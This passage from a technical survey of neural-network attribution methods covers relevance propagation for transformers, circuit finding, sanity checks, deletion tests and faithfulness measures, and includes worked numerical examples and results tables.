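They tested the method on nine datasets by starting from an empty input and restoring its parts in order of relevance. If the explanation is good, the probability of the correct class rises early, so its average over the whole process is higher. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, this average was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for gradient×input and 0.908 for the new method. Freezing only the normalisation, the simpler of the two changes, gave 0.907, which is nearly all of the improvement on this dataset, while freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855. The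 new method, which combines both changes, scored highest on all nine datasets, although on handwritten digits it scored only 0.948, compared with 0.942 for gradient×input.

The disadvantage is that the explanation treats the attention weights as fixed. It divides 3.5 between the two tokens but can't show why the first one had a weight of 0.75. If a question directs a model's attention to one sentence of a long text, the words of the question may receive too little relevance, because part of their effect passes through the queries.

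### Passing relevance through the attention weights

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also assigns relevance to the attention weights. It first divides the relevance of y among the terms pᵢvᵢ in proportion to their size, then splits each term's share equally between its two factors. In the example, the values receive 1.5 and 0.25, and the attention weights receive the same amounts, so the total is again 3.5.

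For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion at the input itself. If rᵢ is the relevance that has reached attention weight pᵢ, the matching score qᵢ receives

qᵢ × (rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ)

For the first token, this is 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21. The second token receives 0 because its matching score is 0. Splitting the 0.21 equally again gives about 0.10 each to the query and the key behind the first score.

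Of the 1.75 in relevance that reached the attention weights, 1.54 therefore goes no further. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, since softmax produces positive weights even without any input, and they count it as preserved. The token scores still add up to much less than the output.

They pass each number's relevance straight through normalisation, much as Ali and colleagues do, and derive this rule from a Taylor expansion at zero. They do the same for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use instead of ReLU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues', had no special rule for these functions.

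As with ReLU networks, the derivations do not determine which rules are right. Achtibat and colleagues expand softmax at the input and keep the bias, but expand normalisation at zero and leave the bias out. They justify these choices partly by numerical stability and test results.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. For example, if a × b × c = 12 and relevance is split equally at each multiplication, then a, b and c receive relevance scores of (3, 3, 6) when the network computes a × b first, but (6, 3, 3) when it computes b × c first.

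### Comparisons with gradient methods

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on an image transformer and three language models. For ViT-B-16 and LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced parts of the input with zeros, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. The table gives the area between the two curves of the model's score, and a larger area is better. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, it gives the share of correctly answered SQuAD v2 questions for which the token ranked most relevant was inside the marked answer.

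| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% | 5% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
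| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP was best or tied for best in every column, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad used only 20 steps or samples, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues had used for a translation network. On photographs, most of AttnLRP's gain came from the γ rule in the linear layers. Adding that rule raised the version with constant attention weights from 2.53 to 6.06, and also explaining the attention weights added only another 0.13.

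Much of the gain on Mixtral also came from outside the attention layers. The new attention rules raised the share from 50% to 70%, rules for layers that multiply two computed signals raised it to 78%, and a rule for the softmax that selects among Mixtral's subnetworks raised it to 96%. The question-answering test assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

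More recent work on image transformers still often keeps the attention weights constant. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) keeps them constant in a new version of the αβ rule, which located objects on ViT-B-16 better than every method it was compared with. Letting full gradients pass through the attention block instead reduced its localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. This supports keeping attention weights constant for locating objects, but an explanation can locate an object well without showing what the network used.

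AttnLRP takes one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing activations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it for forecasting models as gradient×input with altered derivatives. Methods that suppress one token at a time need a forward pass for each token but use little memory. On four 40 GB GPUs, such a method could explain a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 model on 4,096 tokens of text, while AttnLRP ran out of memory.

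### One rule for each operation

AttnLRP's software replaces whole modules, such as an attention layer, and needs an adapted copy of every model design it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph, the record of operations that software already keeps to compute gradients.

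This record lacks some values that relevance propagation needs. To divide the relevance of c = a + b, the method has to know a and b, but the software does not store them because both derivatives are 1 whatever their values. DynamicLRP then creates what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise:

1. It postpones the division and continues through the graph towards the input.
2. When it reaches an operation with a stored value, it repeats the forward steps from there to recover a, and does the same for b.
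3. It divides the relevance of c and sends the shares through the operations it passed while searching.

Skip connections can make two branches wait for each other. When this happens, DynamicLRP searches ahead of the normal order until it finds the missing values.

DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 image, text and sound models, without model-specific code. This shows that it runs on many designs, but not that its rules suit them. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. Bach and colleagues had called this split unrealistic for many problems because it makes negative terms appear to support the result.

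On ViT-B-16 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the two removal curves, while integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient×input scored about 0. The equal scores are unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP's rules to behave like AttnLRP's for image transformers and skipped softmax.

| Method | Area between curves | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
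|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | −0.003 | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | Not measurable | Over 12 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |

Lee and Millan Arias explained the answers of RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large to SQuAD v2 questions. The highest-scoring token was inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, and inside the correct answer in 93.7% and 95.1%. The model's own answer is the better standard, since an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. But they ran no gradient method on these models, so the figures do not show an advantage over gradients.

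### Finding circuits inside language models

Relevance propagation assigns scores to every layer on its way to the input, so it can also show which internal parts of a model matter. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass early to measure the relevance of attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer. Achtibat and colleagues later used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responded to text about cold places. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying the second neuron might have been enough to cause this, so the example gives little evidence of how much the first one mattered.

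A circuit is a group of components that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard way to find one is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value for a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Because this takes a separate run for each component, researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient of the output measure L:

(a_patch − a_original) × ∂L/∂a

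*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with the component's relevance divided by its activation. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the z⁺ rule gives x₁ a relevance of 3, so this ratio is 3/2 = 1.5, while the gradient is 2. The gradient-based and relevance-based estimates each take two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the place. B gave an object to A", where the model must predict the final name. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the RelP estimates.

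Comparing the scores with actual interventions gives stronger evidence than a convincing heatmap. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the GPT-2 Large result as the example to highlight, and the gains were smaller for attention outputs. The attention rule they describe holds the attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later attention head attends.

In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it used less computation. Both tests used prepared pairs of prompts and measured a single predicted token, and the researchers leave free-form text to future work.

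### One map for each generated token

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. An attribution explains one of these scores in one context.

Achtibat and colleagues asked LLaMa 2-7b how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. The model had written "the 1922 expedition reached 8," and its next token was "3". Their relevance map explains the score of "3" after those words, but not why the model had written "8" or why it answered in a full sentence.

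A complete explanation of a 200-token answer therefore needs 200 maps, one for each token. Each new token becomes an input to the next step, so the maps grow, and for a 1,000-token prompt they contain 219,900 scores in total. Some of the relevance also goes to tokens the model generated earlier, and tracing it back to the prompt requires the maps for those tokens too.

Adding the maps for several tokens together makes them easier to read. For Mixtral, which answers in full sentences, Achtibat and colleagues added only the maps of the tokens that made up the correct answer. The sum explains the total score of those tokens, but if a word in the prompt supports one token and counts against another, its scores can cancel. Someone must also decide which part of the answer matters, which is harder for an essay than for a name or a date.

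As with class scores, a token's score alone doesn't show why the model scored it higher than another token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore explained the difference between two names' scores.

### Attributions as help for a second model

Relevance maps are hard to judge in translation because there are so many of them: each output word has its own scores over the source sentence. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps help a second model reproduce a translation. They computed maps from a trained teacher model, inserted them into the attention layers of an untrained student, and trained the student on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs. Their main measure was BLEU, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

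The comparison covered eight methods, including the plain gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, but no form of relevance propagation. With maps from the teacher Marian-MT, the largest gains over a student without maps were 20.0 BLEU points for German to English, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. The teacher's attention weights, value zeroing (which removes one token's value and measures the effect) and gradient×input at the encoder's last layer gave the most helpful maps. The other gradient methods helped less. With the larger teacher mBART, value zeroing was always best, while attention maps made German translations worse with three of the four ways of inserting them.

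Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps with the target sentence known and gave them to the student during testing as well as training. A map can therefore reveal the length of the translation and which source word belongs at each position, so these gains are not ordinary improvements in translation. The researchers call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods.

Even when used only to compare methods, the test partly measures how easily a student can use a map. Attention weights have an advantage because they go back into an attention layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also took the most helpful gradient×input scores from the encoder's last layer and the less helpful ones from its first, so the choice of layer may explain that difference. When they trained another transformer to reconstruct the maps, the methods whose most important scores it reproduced best also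 helped the student most. A map that a transformer learns easily could therefore rank above one that describes the teacher more accurately.

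## Checking that a heatmap reflects the model

Researchers call a heatmap faithful if it reflects how the network computed its prediction. A heatmap can look convincing, or even help a second model, without being faithful. Since nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, researchers change the network or the input and check whether the heatmap and the output respond as expected.

Judging a heatmap by its appearance is a poor substitute for these checks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, to photographs and got pictures much like some saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also catch people's attention. The maps therefore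 tend to match human expectations whether or not they reflect the model.

### Randomising the weights

The simplest check is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes. In the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, the user computes a map for the trained network, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, and computes a new map for the same input and class. The user then repeats this for each layer below, keeping the earlier replacements, until no trained weights remain. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the user can instead shuffle a layer's trained weights. If the maps stay alike throughout, they can't depend much on what the network has learned.

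Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, and also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing images. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but they confirmed that guided backpropagation gives the same map when the last layer is randomised.

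For gradient×input and integrated gradients, the result of randomising layers depends on whether the map keeps its signs. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised. The absolute scores kept a high rank correlation with the original ones, but the correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random, especially for a digit on a background of zeros.

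Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of normally trained networks. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so its map could easily be mistaken for an explanation of a network that recognises digits.

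If a map fails these tests by staying the same when the last layer changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in that layer. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, since a method that used the weights just to seed a random picture would also pass.

### Why positive rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to relevance propagation and found that deep Taylor decomposition and several LRP rules also failed. The cause is the way these rules divide relevance. Under the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose that a network has two units in every layer and that the shares are the same throughout:

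| | To the first unit below | To the second unit below |
|---|---|---|
| From the first unit | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| From the second unit | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An explanation of either class starts with all the relevance on that class's unit.

| Layers down | Explanation of the first class | Explanation of the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
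| 4 | (0.433, 0.567) | (0.425, 0.575) |

Each layer mixes the relevance again and shrinks the difference between the two explanations to 30% of its previous size, so they are almost the same four layers down.

Passing relevance down several layers amounts to multiplying their tables of shares as matrices, and the rows of the product become more and more alike. If all the rows are multiples of a single row, the matrix has rank one, and the relevance that enters at the top can change only the strength of the pattern at the bottom, not its shape. Users usually rescale a map before drawing it, which removes the difference in strength too. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of non-negative matrices approach rank one under fairly general conditions, even if the matrices differ from layer to layer. Convergence across the whole image is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes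 relevance only to nearby positions.

Negative shares can prevent convergence. With shares of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which also add up to 1, the two explanations are (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers and continue to move apart. The basic rule allows negative shares, and its maps do not converge. The αβ rule also allows them, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps still converged with the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1. With sufficiently large values of α and β, the maps did not converge, but they were noisy.

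To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues propagated random relevance down from an upper layer and compared the directions of the results. They tested the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions included the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

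The maps for different classes were correspondingly similar. On one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard datasets show one class of object per image, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it was computed for.

Composite rules, which use the basic rule near the output, make the map change with the class. But *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* notes that the upper layers can then only strengthen or weaken parts of a fixed pattern. If the last convolutional layer is an 8×8 grid, the class affects the strength of each of the 64 cells but not the details inside them. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite rule did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50, whose only fully connected layer receives an average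 over all positions.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should change when the weights change, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly in the randomisation test but well in a test that changes the input instead. Blurring the patches that these methods ranked highest lowered the network's output more than blurring those ranked highest by the gradient, gradient×input or integrated gradients.

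One reason for the discrepancy is that noisy maps do well in the randomisation test. A common measure of how alike two maps are is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares them patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this helps them pass.

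Randomising the top layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strongly activated areas also tend to remain important. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, random weights then have at most about a 3% chance of making the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one.

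Skip connections let some of the signal bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. This limit is reasonable, but there is also evidence against the z⁺ rule that doesn't depend on the test. Sixt and colleagues compared the rule's explanations of two classes in the same undamaged network and found them almost identical. Shared lower layers are a good reason for the maps to overlap, but not to that extent.

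The outcome of the randomisation test also depends on its setup. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) trained networks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that the result varies with how the weights are randomised.

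Some propagation rules still have this problem on newer networks. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the αβ maps for the image transformer ViT-B/16 kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer was randomized, the highest of all the methods compared. The paper also describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network, and this distribution changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized. So the calculation depends on the weights, but combining the paths into one score per pixel removes much of that dependence from the heatmap.

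### Removing parts of the input

Another kind of check changes the input and leaves the network unchanged, as the tests of transformer methods above do. In deletion, also called pixel flipping, researchers remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first. In insertion, they start with an empty image and restore those parts first. If the ranking is faithful, the area under the curve of the network's output is small for deletion and large for insertion.

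Removing a feature means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can decide the test's result. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), gradient×input and the z⁺ rule both rank x₁ first. Replacing x₁ with 0 (black) lowers the output from 3 to 1, as expected for an important feature, but replacing it with 3 (white) raises the output to 5, so the same ranking fails the test. Gradient×input gave x₁ a score of 4, yet replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by only 2, because the change moves the input into another linear region, where h₂ is active.

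A partly blacked-out photograph is also unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may have responded to the strange black shapes. This objection applies to the comparisons between AttnLRP and gradient methods in the previous section, because Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input with zeros. Blurred patches look more natural, but they may still contain some of the evidence the test is supposed to remove.

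In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this problem called remove and retrain (ROAR). The user replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every image with the average colour and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has trained on such images, their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. Sixt and colleagues report that in the original experiments, replacing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than replacing randomly chosen pixels.

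However, ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map gives the second feature a score of zero. After the first is removed, the retrained network can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map appears wrong. The removed pixels can also reveal the object's class if they form its outline.

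Newer methods optimise insertion and deletion scores directly. Gu and colleagues search for small sets of image regions that preserve the model's output on their own, then start a full ranking with these sets. In one example, this raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889. They also used the regions to correct answers by two vision-language models, with one mask per image, and succeeded in 94.44% and 96.00% of cases. These results show that the chosen regions affect the output. They are weaker evidence that the search explains ordinary predictions better than a gradient does, because the search optimises the same quantity that the test measures and may favour regions that matter only in masked images.

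### Deletion tests on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) illustrates how much the method of removal can matter. The researchers trained a transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In the deletion tests, they removed 5% of the patches at a time and recorded the model's confidence.

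They removed patches in four ways. Two replaced the patch with black or white values outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and a third replaced it with the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the values unchanged but stopped the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

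| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over the image.

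With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random order. Even the random order scored close to one third, which is the confidence of a uniform guess among three classes. This suggests that a few black patches anywhere in the scan are enough to destroy the prediction. With attention masking, the same maps were all clearly better than a random order, so testing with black patches alone would have made them look worthless.

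Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the best two in every column, and the differences between them were smaller than the margins of error. The study's clearer finding is that an unsuitable replacement can hide real differences between good and bad maps. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without introducing impossible intensities, but a scan with missing patches is probably still unusual for a model trained on complete ones.

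Another pitfall is comparing class-specific heatmaps with ones that don't depend on the class. Grad-CAM explains a chosen class, whereas the last layer's attention weights are the same for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of each class-specific method over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while the plain attention weights scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from explaining a specific class. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, so the class may not account for the whole change.

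The methods' scores did not match how their maps looked. On one malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, although Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the deletion tests. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should also reflect the reasons for a wrong prediction, but the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

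### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can check a heatmap without altering the input if they already know which parts matter. With ordinary photographs, they often check whether the highest scores fall on the labelled object. This assumes that the network used the object, but it may have recognised a cow partly by the grass. Objects also tend to be in the middle of the picture, so a method that always points to the centre does well on this check.

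*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, describes a benchmark designed to avoid both problems. The network receives a computer-generated picture of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface and a question, such as what colour a particular cube is. The background contains no useful information, and the question determines which objects are relevant. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve counting or comparing objects. One measure of a heatmap is the share of its relevance that falls on the relevant objects, and another is the share of its highest-scoring pixels that fall on them.

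The z⁺ rule did particularly well on this benchmark, which seemed to contradict the finding that its maps do not depend on the later layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might matter mainly in very deep networks.

To test this, Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 of its z⁺ maps. The map did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", but it highlighted different objects when they changed the question.

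The network's design explains both results. It divides the picture into an 8×8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of grid positions and attaches the question to every pair before the later layers process them. The activations are therefore stronger where the picture matches the question. The z⁺ map reflects this match, so it highlights the right object without depending on the answer. If someone retrained the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" whenever it had answered "cube", the map would look the same. A high score on the benchmark is good evidence that a map locates the relevant object, but not that it explains why the network gave one answer rather than another.

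Someone can also know the answer to a task without knowing how the network solves it. A network can reach the correct answer in an unexpected way, and a faithful heatmap would then get a low score.

### Small changes that alter the map

Another check is whether changes to the input that preserve the prediction also preserve the map. In the two-unit network, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, −1). If x₂ rises to 1.01, h₂ switches on and the gradient becomes (1, 0), but the output is still 1.

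An attacker can search for such changes. Ghorbani and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate explanations (cited by Adebayo and colleagues), and Dombrowski and colleagues show that image changes too small to see can alter saliency maps (cited by Poolpol and colleagues). *Playing the Network Backward* describes a defence proposed by Dombrowski and colleagues, which replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation called Softplus, log(1 + exp(u)). With Softplus, the gradient in the example is about (0.96, −0.23) at both points. But the output at (1, 1) rises from 1 to 2.01, so the stable map explains a noticeably different function. A sharper Softplus would stay closer to the original network but smooth the gradient less.

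Small changes to the model can have the same effect. Suppose that x₂ is half of x₁ in every real input, as it is at (2, 1). Adding 10 × (x₂ − x₁/2) to the network's output changes no real prediction, but changes the gradient at (2, 1) from (2, −1) to (−3, 9) and gradient×input from (4, −1) to (−6, 9). The new scores are correct for the altered function, but they depend on its behaviour for inputs that never occur. A developer could use this to hide which features a model relies on. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Viering and colleagues, who produced arbitrary Grad-CAM maps by changing a network's architecture only slightly.

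A map's stability therefore does not determine whether it is faithful or informative. *Playing the Network Backward* compares methods on ViT-B/16 using three measures: how much of the attribution falls on the object (higher is better), a pixel-flipping test over the first 20% of removals (lower is better), and how much the map can change when the input changes slightly (lower is better).

| Method | Attribution on the object | Pixel flipping | Largest change in the map |
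|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| αβ rule adapted for locating objects | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

A different method does best on each measure. The unmodified αβ rule produces the most stable maps, but its maps also kept the most structure when the network's weights were random. Its maps may be stable partly because they respond weakly to both the network and the input.

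## Deciding which other inputs an explanation covers

The gradient of the two-unit network at (2, 1) is (2, −1), so increasing the second feature, x₂, should lower the score by the same amount. This holds for small increases but not for larger ones.

| x₂, with x₁ = 2 | Score predicted from the gradient | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 |

Between x₂ = 2 and x₂ = 4, both units are active and their changes cancel, so the score stays at 2. Above 4, only h₂ is active and raising x₂ increases the score.

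An explanation's region of validity is the set of inputs for which it gives the right answer. For a gradient, this includes at least the linear region containing the explained input. The nearest border of that region here is the line x₂ = x₁, about 0.71 from the input, but neither of the gradient's two numbers gives this distance.

For positive inputs, the inequality x₂ ≤ x₁ fully describes the linear region. A larger network needs up to one such inequality per unit, and each can involve every pixel. Software can easily check whether another image activates the same units, but the list of inequalities would be too long for a person to read. The region is probably also too small to contain another real photograph.

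A gradient can be useful slightly beyond its linear region. At x₂ = 2.2, it predicts a score of 1.8 and the actual score is 2, which may be close enough. The region of validity therefore also depends on how much error the user accepts.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of how well an explanation carries over to other inputs. They consider a classifier that gives each input x a label, and a method that gives it an explanation e(x):

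consistency at x = P(x′ has the same label as x, given that e(x′) = e(x))

sufficiency at x = P(x′ has the same label as x, given that e(x) applies to x′)

Here x′ is a random input from the data people will use the classifier on. Suppose the classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of pictures with exactly this explanation that the classifier labels "savannah". Sufficiency is the share of all pictures containing a zebra that it labels "savannah", including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

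A gradient alone does not guarantee consistency, because it determines a linear formula only up to a constant. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the explanation must also include this constant. Even the full formula does not always determine the label. Suppose the two-unit network answers "yes" if its score is at least 2.5. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) share the formula 2x₁ − x₂, but their scores are 3 and 1.5, so they get different labels. To recover the label, a reader also needs the feature values or the score.

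Dasgupta and colleagues say that SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the output minus a fixed constant. For a yes-or-no classifier with a single score, the same argument applies to any attribution that adds up to the output, including deep Taylor scores in a suitable network and the uninformative split (1.5, 1.5). Perfect consistency therefore shows that the label can be recovered from the scores, even if they are divided arbitrarily among the features.

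An explanation's sufficiency is undefined until we specify which inputs it covers. If we keep x₁ at 2 and draw x₂ uniformly from 0 to 6, the network outputs "yes" when x₂ is at most 1.5 or at least 4.5. The sufficiency of the gradient at (2, 1) depends on which of these inputs we take it to cover.

| Assumed scope | Values of x₂ | Share with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the explained input | 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% |
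| Same linear region | 0 to 2 | 75% |
| Everywhere | 0 to 6 | 50% |

Dasgupta and colleagues therefore evaluate attribution methods only for consistency. Sufficiency suits rules that assign the same label everywhere they apply, but the middle row also shows that it is an awkward measure for linear explanations. Throughout this region, the formula 2x₁ − x₂ gives the exact score and correctly predicts that the label changes at x₂ = 1.5, yet its sufficiency is only 75%.

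Consistency and sufficiency can be estimated from data only if the same explanation recurs or applies to several inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using several methods that explain a prediction by highlighting words. Highlighting the most influential word gave an estimated consistency of 0.69. Highlighting every word gave an estimate of 0 because no two reviews had the same explanation, although the method's true consistency is 1. They proved that if all explanations are different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one whose consistency and sufficiency are both 0.5.

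Heatmaps with thousands of decimal numbers almost never repeat exactly. Simplifying the explanations can help, but how much depends on the dataset. When Dasgupta and colleagues kept only the signs of SHAP scores, estimated consistency rose from 0.02 to 0.68 on an income dataset, but only from 0 to 0.02 on a heart disease dataset.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to infer what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

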